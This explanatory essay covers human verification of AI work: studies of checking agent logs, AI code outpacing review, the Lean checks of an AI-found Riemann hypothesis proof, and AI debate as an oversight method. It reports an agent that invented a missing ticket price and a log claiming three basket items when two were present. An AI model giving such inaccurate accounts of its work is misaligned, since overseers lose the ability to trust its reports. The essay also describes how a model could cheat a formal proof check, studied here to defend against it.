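The mistakes were small but changed the answer. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and made up an estimate. Only three participants noticed, and none of them found the correct total. In the failed pizza order, the agent had added three items to the basket according to the log, and the participant believed this, but the basket contained only two.

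Many participants found the logs too long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three kinds of summary in the second study. These were a flowchart of the agent's actions, a short text with links to screenshots, and a list of the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants gave an acceptable verdict 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the list. The tasks were different for each summary, which may explain some of the gap.

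Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's approach seemed reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website and looked up the price, but not that it read the wrong line. Summaries like this reduce the number of steps a person reads but can increase the share of errors they miss.

For the third study, the researchers combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the full log and linked each item to the relevant evidence. Each participant judged four answers with this interface and four with a version of the original one. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the table follow from the researchers' reported averages.

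| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface didn't reduce the number of false acceptances. The small rise in correct verdicts came entirely from two fewer false rejections, which could easily be chance. Participants caught errors faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But they also became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, perhaps because the interface put a green tick next to each requirement that the agent had assessed as met.

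These studies were small, and participants in the last one had about five minutes per answer. Several said they would check less carefully in everyday life. The researchers wrote the summaries by hand, so automatically generated ones might contain more mistakes.

### AI writes code faster than people can review it

People can check longer solutions by spending more time on each, but AI is also increasing the number of solutions. The best evidence comes from software companies, where developers usually submit each change to a program as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the shared code.

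*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. By the end of the study, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median length of a pull request had also grown, from 35 lines to 61.

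The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The table combines these percentages with the growth in volume, assuming both sets of figures start at roughly the same date.

| For every 100 pull requests at the start | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
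| Reviewed with a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than before, even counting only reviews with comments. But nine times as many changes went through without any human review. AI tools did much of the remaining review, and the share of pull requests they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

It isn't clear that this harmed the software. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed about the same, and they were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature soon after an AI-written change. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that such measures can miss security incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain. Some of the lost human reviews may have been unnecessary, since an approval without comments doesn't show that anyone read the code carefully. The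 company had unusually generous access to AI, so other companies may change more slowly.

Developers at a large multinational company report similar pressure. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 of them in July and August 2026 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Among those who were already working before AI-assisted coding, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. About 47% said it was now more common for them to review code less thoroughly than they wanted to, and 19% said it was less common. These figures reflect opinions rather than counts of missed bugs, and only about 9% of the developers who received the survey took part.

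Most developers who used AI to review code thought it made their reviews better and faster, but they reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than other developers did. This suggests that the tools haven't solved the problem. It probably doesn't mean that they slow reviewers down, because people with the most code to review have the most reason to use them.

One reason may be that people have to check the tools' output. In a talk, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Maja Trębacz of OpenAI described the company's AI code reviewer, which reviewed every internal pull request (Trębacz, 2025). Trębacz sometimes thought one of the reviewer's comments was wrong and discovered only after an hour of careful work that it was right. In the time model, r was 60 minutes for such a comment. A developer who accepted the comment immediately would have saved an hour, but would also have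 accepted it if it had been wrong.

Open-source projects for AI research show a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found signs of AI use in 17% of their pull requests by the end of the period it studied. People reviewed about 80% of the other pull requests throughout, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared after the researchers adjusted for how much each contributor submitted, so a few prolific contributors may explain it. But human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code over time, which suggests they were giving each line less attention.

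### Will people check a shrinking share of the work?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the cost of doing a task with AI to fall much faster than the cost of having a person verify the result. They argue that companies across the economy will then have AI do more and more work that they can't afford to check.

In one economic model, each task has a cost to automate and a cost to verify. The cost of automating it falls as computing power and available knowledge grow. The cost of verifying it is w × t/S, where w is an expert's wage, t is the time a mistake takes to become apparent and S is the expert's experience. A programmer finds out almost immediately if a program won't compile, but an investor may wait years to learn whether an investment was good. Experience reduces the cost because an expert can often predict the outcome without waiting. But if experts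 with twice the experience charge three times as much, verification costs 50% more.

A company can safely use AI for a task if automating it costs less than a human worker and verifying the result costs less than the company is willing to pay. Catalini and colleagues call the fraction of tasks that meet both conditions the verifiable share. They worry most about tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, because competition may push companies to automate them anyway.

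The name "verifiable share" is a little misleading, because it measures verifiable tasks as a share of all tasks, not just the automated ones. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, companies can currently automate 40 and afford to verify 30 of those. Later, they can automate 80 and verify 45. The verifiable share has risen from 30% to 45%, but the proportion of automated tasks that people can check has fallen from 75% to 56%. Cheaper automation can't reduce the verifiable share, since it only adds to the tasks that companies can automate, but it can reduce the proportion of AI's work that people can check. The software company's figures fit this pattern, since reviewers commented on more pull requests than before but on a smaller proportion of them.

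The forecast depends heavily on the assumption that computing power lowers the cost of automation but not of verification. Formal proofs are an obvious counterexample, because computers have made them far easier to check. Catalini and colleagues deal with such cases by definition. Once a check becomes measurable, as when a program has to pass a test, they count it as work that machines do. "Verification" then covers only what machines can't yet check, so it isn't surprising that it stays expensive. The model doesn't estimate how large that remainder is, which is the more useful question.

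The length of a solution doesn't appear in the formula either. The kernel can check a 13-million-line formal proof within hours, whereas a one-sentence recommendation to live on bison and broccoli might take years to test. The tasks that worry these economists most are hard to check because evidence takes a long time to arrive, and dividing the solution into shorter pieces wouldn't help. The formula may overstate the burden of waiting, though, because an expert can do other work in the meantime. The economists justify how the formula treats waiting by saying that the expert remains responsible for any mistake until the outcome is known.

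In their model, the verifiable share itself can fall if people lose expertise. Junior workers have traditionally learned to judge work by doing routine tasks, many of which AI is taking over. If the next generation of experts had half as much experience and earned the same wages, each verification would cost twice as much. Reviewing code may already be becoming less useful as training. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 62% of developers agreed that it now felt less like an opportunity for mentoring, and 19% disagreed. Catalini and colleagues expect people to increasingly need time set aside to practise tasks that AI could do more cheaply, so that they can still judge the results.

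## What did people check in the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis?

Nobody has read the entire 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in it within a day of its release. They checked the statement being proved and how the tests were run, and relied on machines to check the proof itself.

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the release as a four-page note and an archive of Lean code containing about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with no explanatory paper. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument, so he couldn't vouch for it as Hales could for his proof of the Kepler conjecture. He also said that a written version ran to more than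 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later admitted this was a joke and that the true length was about 60,000 pages.

Anthropic's shares had begun trading the day before, which gave sceptics a reason to question the timing, but the checks that followed did not depend on anyone's motives. They answered four questions that Kevin Buzzard had published eight days earlier: whether the formal statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof exploits a fault in the checker.

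### Is the statement right?

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1, ζ(s) is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. It equals 0 at every negative even number, and these are called its trivial zeros. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the other zeros have real part 1/2. The zeros determine how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

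Mathlib already contained a formal version of the Riemann hypothesis: for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so −2(n + 1) gives exactly the trivial zeros. The statement excludes s = 1 because Lean's version of ζ has to return some number there, even though the sum is infinite.

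Changing one symbol could make this statement worthless. If n could be any complex number, every s would equal −2(n + 1) with n = −s/2 − 1. The statement would then exclude every s, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it. Only a person who knows what the hypothesis means can rule out such a mistake. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the statement. Maier reports that volunteers also read the definitions by hand after the release.

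Volunteers also had some mechanical evidence that the statement was strong enough. Under Robin's inequality, the sum of a number's divisors, σ(n), is less than e^γ × n × ln(ln n) for every n above 5,040, where e^γ is about 1.781. The divisors of 5,040 add up to 19,344, just above the bound of about 19,237. For 10,080, they add up to 39,312, below the bound of about 39,877.

Mathematicians have long known that Robin's inequality holds for all n above 5,040 exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true. Maier reports that the new proof, combined with an existing formalisation, yields the inequality in Lean. This derivation would have failed if Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis had been much too weak. A reader can also understand the inequality without knowing how Mathlib defines the zeta function.

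### Does the code compile?

When Lean compiles a proof, it processes each file and rejects any proof that doesn't work. This is almost entirely automatic, but someone has to find a big enough computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer quickly ran out of memory. He recounts on Xena that he declined to make any claims about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

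*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) is the most detailed public record of the checks on the Riemann proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, reported that all 175,187 modules (separate files of Lean code) compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of the announcement. He also found that the 8,322 Mathlib files in his build were identical, byte for byte, to the official ones. This ruled out any change to the zeta function's definition in a local copy. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same proof file.

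Lean code can run other programs while it compiles, so code from an untrusted author could delete files or tamper with the result of Lean's check. Volunteers therefore repeated the build in a sandbox, which cut it off from the network and the rest of the machine, and got the same result. They also exported the proof to a plain data file, which can't run anything, and gave that file to the other checkers.

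### Does it prove that statement?

The last line of a long program can look right but mean something else. For example, one of the 175,187 files could define a second function called "zeta" that is never 0, which would make the hypothesis trivially true of that function. Nobody could find such a trick by reading 17 million lines.

Volunteers instead wrote a short "challenge" file that states the theorems without proving them and imports only Mathlib. Two tools, comparator and con-leche, then compared these statements and all the definitions they depend on with what Alpöge's code proved, and both found an exact match. People had to confirm that the challenge file said what it should, which was a small job because it contains only five statements, one for the Riemann hypothesis and four for related results. These include a version of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe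 primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ... Maier notes that the name "generalized Riemann hypothesis" often covers many more functions than these.

This check also answers a complaint about the rest of the library. Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says critics had found vacuous intermediate definitions, meaning that nothing satisfies them. A vacuous definition would matter in the final statement, but in the middle of a proof it doesn't affect the result, because Lean can't use a lemma about objects that don't exist to prove anything about the zeta function. The lemma could still mislead a reader who takes its name at face value.

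An author could also cheat by adding an axiom. Someone who declares the Riemann hypothesis to be an axiom can "prove" it in one line, so Sutherland had Lean list every axiom the five theorems depend on. It listed only three, all standard in Lean. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, another lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection, and the third lets a proof treat related objects as equal.

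### Do independent checkers accept it?

Some of the code skips the checks that Lean normally makes before passing a proof to the kernel. This is legitimate, but it leaves the kernel as the only safeguard, and the summer's soundness bugs had shown that one kernel isn't always enough. The table shows how far Sutherland had got by 22:05 UTC on 20 November.

| Checker | Result | Details |
|---|---|---|
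| Lean's kernel, one module at a time | Accepted | All 175,187 modules |
| Nanoda, on the exported proof | Accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| Con-leche, newer version, on the exported proof | Accepted | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| Lean4lean, one module at a time | Accepted | Five modules needed a higher step limit |
| Con-leche and con-ron, older versions | No verdict | Did not support one type of definition in the proof |
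| Lean's kernel, on the exported proof | Still running | Can use only one thread |

People had to interpret the machines' results. Five modules at first failed in lean4lean because they reached its default step limit, and passed when Sutherland raised the limit. The older checkers stopped with an error code that meant "not supported" rather than "wrong". A hurried reader could have mistaken either result for a flaw in the proof, or dismissed a real rejection as another technical problem.

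The communities published their certification at 13:55 on 21 November. It lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof, although Maier writes that this run still had not produced a result on the morning of the 22nd. Perhaps someone else had finished sooner. The discrepancy matters little for the theorem, since the same kernel had already accepted every module separately. But Buzzard was still waiting for the full comparator run, so even experts differed over how much checking was enough.

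### Did anyone have to trust Claude?

Marro and colleagues argue that if an AI system writes a formal proof too long to read, people have to trust the system they are trying to evaluate. The Riemann proof closely fits that description. At 50 lines an hour, the speed guessed earlier for reading definitions, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 174 years to read its 17.4 million lines.

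None of these checks depends on Claude being honest or good at mathematics. If Claude had tried to pass off a false proof by changing the meaning of the statement, the comparison with the challenge file would have exposed the change. An extra assumption would have appeared in the list of axioms. Tampering with the computer during compilation would not have affected a checker that read the exported file on another machine. The remaining option was a proof that exploited a fault in the kernel, but nanoda, lean4lean and con-leche would have had to accept that proof too.

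People only had to trust a statement of a few lines, the definitions in Mathlib and a handful of small programs. They could examine all of these without reading the proof, and many people had done so before the proof existed. Marro and colleagues' argument therefore fails here as a claim about whether the theorem is true.

Claude was also involved in the checking, which is a complication. Sutherland and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein both used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run their tests. Rubinstein describes his checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). Claude had also written con-leche. Its involvement would be a much stronger objection if everyone had asked Claude to run the tests and read only its summary.

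As a safeguard, other people can repeat the work without Claude. Sutherland published the exported proof, the logs and the commands, along with a digital fingerprint of each file so that people can check whether they have the same version. Anyone whose computer has about 50 gigabytes of memory could run con-leche on the proof in a few minutes. People who distrust con-leche because of its origin can use nanoda or Lean's own kernel instead.

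This success depended on unusual conditions. The hypothesis is short and famous, and Mathlib already had the definitions it needs. Experts had settled the statement beforehand, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could adjust it to suit the proof. By contrast, the classification of finite simple groups came with thousands of lines of new definitions, and OpenAI's first Yang–Mills theorem turned out to be too weak. Dozens of volunteers with powerful computers also helped because the hypothesis was famous, whereas many of OpenAI's 722 papers had still not been through the same tests five weeks after their release.

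### Does a proof have to be surveyable?

Knowing that the theorem is true is different from knowing why. Philosophers have argued about this since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions with a common border have different colours. Appel and Haken reduced the problem to well over a thousand cases and used a computer to check them.

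In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko discussed the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*. He thought that a proof normally convinces mathematicians, can be put into formal logic, and is surveyable, meaning a person can go through all of it. Nobody could survey the computer's part of this proof. Tymoczko concluded that accepting the theorem meant changing the idea of a proof, because part of the evidence was now an experiment in which people had run a machine and observed the result.

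Tymoczko compared this to a story about a Martian genius called Simon. Simon earns everyone's respect by publishing ordinary proofs. Later he announces results whose proofs are too long to print, says he has verified them himself, and the other Martians accept "Simon says" as a proof. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer had the same form, though people have better reasons to rely on computers.

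Alpöge released the complete Riemann proof in a form that other people's programs could check, and Claude's word was never part of the evidence. Alpöge's unpublished pages make the proof sound like one of Simon's, but Simon's readers had only his word.

In *Computer Proof* (1980), Paul Teller replied to Tymoczko that people need surveyability to check a proof, but that it isn't part of what makes something a proof. On that view, a new way of checking extends what mathematicians can prove without changing what a proof is. Georges Gonthier's formal proof of the four-colour theorem, completed in 2005, partly supports this reply because it removed doubts about the original computer programs, though it did not make the cases any easier to survey.

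Teller's view is harder to defend for the Riemann proof than for the proof of the four-colour theorem. Appel and Haken understood why their computer's calculations were enough to prove the theorem, but even the Riemann proof's author could not explain its whole strategy when he released it.

### Is an unintelligible proof a proof?

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede think it falls short because a real solution to a problem needs both a logical proof, which a machine can check without understanding anything, and an intelligible one, which gives people ideas they can grasp, share and use. The two used to go together because nobody could produce an enormously complicated logical proof without having the ideas first. De Toffoli and Duede argued in *After Math* (2026) that AI has separated them. They were writing about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, two months before the Riemann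 proof.

The same standard also counts against some human work. De Toffoli and Duede cite a famous geometry theorem by William Thurston, who offered a major insight but incomplete proofs. Critics said this could block progress, because other mathematicians could not safely build on the result and would get little credit for filling in the details.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, add that a proof should free people from relying on testimony. Mathematicians often trust one another in practice, but a reader with enough time and training can check an ordinary proof alone. No one working alone can check 17 million lines of Lean by understanding each step.

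A critic could answer that this is partly a dispute about the word "proof". De Toffoli and Duede accept that a formal proof can establish that a theorem is true, and few people claim that the Riemann code explains anything. But "empty" is too strong, because thousands of published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis or one of its generalisations. Mathematicians can now drop that assumption wherever the new proof covers the version used, even if nobody understands why the hypothesis is true.

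One such theorem gives a simple way to prove that a number n is prime. If the hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions, then any n that passes a standard test for every base up to 2(ln n)² is prime. For the 135-digit factors of RSA-896, that means testing fewer than 200,000 bases. Now that the hypothesis has been proved, the method is guaranteed to work, even if nobody understands why the hypothesis is true.

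The mathematician Benjamin Friedman makes a related objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), published a week before the Riemann release. He believes results that Lean has verified, but he calls believing them on that basis "basically an appeal to authority". He argues that mathematicians learn by trying to refute a claim themselves. Someone told that a straight line can't cross a circle at three points might try to picture such a line, and the failed attempt shows why the claim is true. With a certificate, a machine tests the claim instead of the sceptic, and the reader learns nothing from it.

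Friedman is right about what the reader misses, but "authority" covers sources of very different quality. A student can't easily test a professor who says a theorem is true, but can read the statement of the Riemann theorem and run the proof through several checkers written by different programmers. The student still relies on software and hardware, as does a great deal of other mathematics. A person who reads a long proof also relies on memory and on earlier theorems that somebody else checked.

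### What have people learned from the proof?

In the first week, mathematicians worked out the proof's general plan but not its details. On the day of the release, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had understood them and put the Riemann proof last. The proof appeared to use the full power of modern work in two large areas of number theory, the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry.

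*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide to the code, divides the argument into three stages. The first stage, by far the hardest, uses those areas to put an upper bound on certain sums over prime numbers, which measure how unevenly the primes are spread. The bound is about x^(1/2 + 9ε), where ε can be as small as one likes, and it holds throughout stretches of numbers that occur arbitrarily far out.

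The second stage uses this ceiling to rule out zeros with a real part above 1/2. A zero with real part 0.6, for example, would make the sums swing by an amount that grows like x^0.6. When x is 10²⁰, that is 100 times as large as x^0.5, and the ratio keeps growing with x, so the swings would eventually exceed the ceiling. The final stage uses a symmetry of the zeta function. Its non-trivial zeros come in pairs whose real parts add to 1, so a zero at 0.4 would need a partner at 0.6. The second stage rules out all such partners, so every non-trivial zero must have real part exactly 1/2.

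The last two stages use ideas that number theorists already understood, and volunteers checked them separately in Lean by assuming the ceiling. The first stage is more mysterious. Alpöge relates it in a note to Sergei Stepanov's method, which proves a version of the hypothesis for certain curves by constructing polynomials that equal 0 to a high order at many points. This construction has no obvious equivalent for ordinary whole numbers. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating the method using a long chain of transformations called theta lifts.

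Rubinstein is writing a guide to the argument with the help of several AI systems. By 22 November it had reached 265 pages. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to 13 hypotheses in the language of classical number theory, but it proves none of them outright. For now, readers who want to know why they are true have to read the Lean code.

The code has become much shorter. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) reports that volunteers found the final argument directly used only 6.6% of the code, and that most of the rest built the mathematical tools the argument needed. Automatically deleting unused code could remove only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. Then on 25 November, Luke Sernau of Anthropic, working with colleagues and Claude, released a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original, and a more readable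 one of about 300,000 lines.

Sernau's method was to expand the definitions until the proof became one long, flat argument, simplify it across file boundaries, and then repackage it. Some parts needed new mathematics. Claude wrote all the code, but again nobody had to trust it, because the five statements had not changed. Rubinstein ran the compact version through comparator, and all six kernels accepted it after five hours.

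At 50 lines an hour, reading the compact version would take about 38 working weeks instead of 174 years, which a small group of experts could manage. Much of the original length therefore came from how Alpöge and Claude had written the proof rather than from the problem itself, and Alpöge said he expected most of that length to be unnecessary. As of 26 November, however, no mathematician had read the short version through, and dense code may take far longer to understand than to read.

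One obstacle is that mathematicians have traditionally earned credit for proving theorems, not for explaining other people's proofs. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes giving academic credit for a new and compelling "motivated explanation", similar to that for solving an open problem. The Riemann proof would provide many opportunities for such explanations.

### The human-written proof

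A very different proof of the generalized hypothesis appeared on the same day. Alessandro Masullo, a Stanford mathematician, had written a 940-page draft without AI. EconoTimes' *Stanford Professor Releases Draft Claiming General Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (2026) reports that it took 12 years. His colleague Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. Ravi Vakil, also at Stanford, had planned another year of editing and review, but posted the draft early because of Alpöge's announcement.

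About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found in the argument with the help of AI models (Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Conrad described the manuscript as "undergoing major revision", so he may already have known about some of these problems.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Masullo, because his draft was unfinished and Alpöge's code was ready for a machine to check. It still shows how the two kinds of checking differ. Conrad could learn the ideas in the proof by reading it, but after months he had not produced a verdict that other people could rely on. The Lean checks produced one in a day, though the people who ran them learned almost nothing about prime numbers.

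AI tools helped with both proofs, but people had to do different things with the output. Lean rejects a formal proof if a step is missing. When an AI model reports a gap in a 940-page manuscript, an expert has to decide whether the gap is real, whether the theorem depends on that step, and whether the author can repair it.

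## Can a person judge one disputed step instead of the whole solution?

If an AI model reports a gap in a 940-page manuscript, an expert can start with that passage instead of reading from page one. This suggests that when work is too long to read and can't be put into Lean, AI systems could look for errors and a person could judge only the errors they report.

### Evidence of a single error

A witness is a short piece of evidence that a solution contains a specific error. A person can check the witness without reading the rest of the solution. Suppose someone offers a 50-page proof that n² + n + 41 is prime for every natural number n. The formula gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, but 40² + 40 + 41 is 1,681, which is 41 × 41, so the proof must be wrong somewhere.

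This witness is a counterexample. A witness against a program can be a test it fails, and a witness against an argument can be a step that doesn't follow. An invalid step is weaker evidence than a counterexample because the conclusion may still be true. For instance, the wrong factorisation that researchers gave ChatGPT was part of a bad proof of a true statement.

A valid witness proves that the solution contains an error, but the lack of one means only that these particular critics found none within their budget. Marro and colleagues call an answer that survives such a search "critique-resilient" rather than correct.

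The chance that a surviving answer is correct depends on how good the critics are at finding errors. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 answers are wrong. If the critics find a witness for 90% of the wrong ones, 820 answers survive and about 2% of them are wrong. If the critics find a witness for only 30%, 940 survive and about 15% of them are wrong. A person can't tell from a single surviving answer how good the critics were.

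### A dispute over 1,024 steps

A disagreement between two AI systems can help a person find an error. Suppose two systems add up the same account book, with 1,024 entries. They agree on the opening balance, but system A reports a final balance of £8,310 and system B reports £8,130.

In each round, both systems state the balance halfway through the disputed stretch. If their figures differ, the dispute must have begun in the first half; otherwise, it must be about the second half.

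| Round | Balance requested after entry | Do they agree? | Entries still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Yes | 513 to 1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | No | 513 to 768 |
| 3 | 640 | Yes | 641 to 768 |
| 4 | 704 | No | 641 to 704 |
| 5 | 672 | Yes | 673 to 704 |
| 6 | 688 | Yes | 689 to 704 |
| 7 | 696 | Yes | 697 to 704 |
| 8 | 700 | No | 697 to 700 |
| 9 | 698 | Yes | 699 to 700 |
| 10 | 699 | Yes | 700 |

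Both systems give £5,240 as the balance after entry 699. After entry 700, A has £5,330 and B has £5,150. The person looks up the entry and finds a £90 refund from a supplier, so the balance should have gone up. B subtracted the refund instead of adding it.

A book with about a million entries would need only 20 rounds, and the person would still check one entry. The systems find that entry, so the person doesn't have to decide where to look.

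The check proves that B made a mistake, but it proves A's total right only if one of the two systems made no mistakes. If both skipped entry 12, both would report the same wrong balance from then on, and the procedure would never lead anyone to that entry. This is a realistic worry because Goel and colleagues found that different models often make the same mistakes. The procedure also requires each system to work out the correct balance at every point, which is easy for an account book but not for every argument.

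### Debate between AI systems

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using such disputes to train AI. Two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. One system's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

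*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work for a large change to a program. The reviewing system claims that a function returns the wrong value for some input. The coding system defends the function by tracing its steps, and the reviewing system objects to one that relies on a library. The coding system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewing system replies that the company uses a different version of the library. The judge can settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the code.

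Irving and colleagues compared debate with results in complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory they require. They modelled the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If both debaters play perfectly, this judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if that would take exponentially long. One example is deciding who wins from a given position in a version of Go with a limited number of turns.

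The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and say that experiments are needed to show whether debate works with real people and AI systems.

### What the later theorems assume about people

In the 2018 model, an honest debater with limited computing power could lose to a dishonest one. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes protocols that avoid this. The honest side needs only a little more computation than solving the problem would take, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. In the simplest protocol, one system writes out every step of its work, the other points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks that step. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the work.

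People don't always agree about a step, so the researchers also allowed for random variation in human judgement. In their example, an AI system reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to leave out any with clear flaws. It excludes one study and predicts that 75% of people would see a clear flaw in it. If the other system disputes this prediction, human raters judge the study, and the first system wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

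The number of ratings doesn't grow, but it can still be very large. It depends on K, which measures how strongly small changes in people's judgements can affect the final answer. If K is 1, the formula in the written protocol gives about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. That is too many for anyone to run the protocol exactly as written. The researchers' Lean version uses different constants, and the theorem is about how the number of ratings grows rather than how large it is.

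A later paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), counts how many bits the judge has to read when the computation is a network of logic gates, each of which turns two bits into one. For a network of 1,024 gates, the judge needs at most 13 bits. Ten identify the gate that the second debater disputes, and the other three are that gate's inputs and output. For about a million gates, 23 bits are enough. This result again assumes all-powerful debaters.

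In the 2023 theorems, human judgement is the standard of correctness. If most people would judge the disputed step wrongly, the protocol rewards the system that predicts their mistake. The paper's open problems include whether debate can work when people are reliably wrong about some questions. The theorems also cover only arguments that people could, in principle, check by reading every step.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats the person as a verifier who may carry out a check incorrectly, and it includes those errors in its mathematics. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person performs the check wrongly. Someone has to supply both rates for each use. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) replaces the two debaters with a single system that has to prove its answer to the checker.

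### How often did people have to decide?

Marro and colleagues used witnesses to compare the mathematical ability of eight language models. Each model wrote one question, with its own answer, in each of 44 areas, for a total of 352 questions. The other seven models then tried to answer each question, which made 2,464 question–answer pairs.

The experiment removed a question if another model showed that it was badly posed or that the answer from the model that wrote it was wrong. For each remaining question, the model that wrote it could accept another model's answer or claim that it contained a specific error. The two models could then argue for up to five turns each, and the other models judged the claim. If their verdict wasn't unanimous, people decided.

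| Stage | Question–answer pairs |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 2,464 |
| The question passed the first check | 1,897 |
| The model gave an answer | 1,819 |
| The question's author accepted the answer | 1,201 |
| The author alleged an error | 618 |
| People had to decide | 44 |

The AI judges unanimously upheld 566 allegations and rejected 10. People decided the other 44, which is 1.8% of all pairs and about 7% of the alleged errors. These counts add up to 620 rather than 618, so one of the published counts is slightly off. People also judged 17 disputes about the questions themselves and another 125 claims from trial runs and earlier attempts to write valid questions.

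All the human adjudicators had a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science, and the work took about 90 person-hours. Judging each alleged error took about half an hour on average if that total covers all 186, or about an hour and a half if it covers only the 61 from the main experiment.

A judge's self-contradictory vote could take up an expert's time even when the mathematics is not in doubt. In one case, a model had confused two measures of the size of an operator, which is similar to a matrix. For eigenvalues 3 and 4, one measure is √(3² + 4²) = 5 and the other is 3 + 4 = 7. The model admitted the mistake and the stronger judges upheld the allegation, but GPT-3.5 voted to reject it while explaining that the criticism was valid.

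### Could a weaker judge do the same job?

Marro and colleagues used weak models as stand-ins for people to test whether people could still judge such disputes if AI systems became much better than them at mathematics. When GPT-3.5 replaced the human adjudicators, the eight models came out in the same order. Each of the other models, used as adjudicator, gave the same order or almost the same.

That is less impressive than it sounds, because people decided only about 2% of the outcomes behind the ranking, so changing their verdicts could hardly have affected the order.

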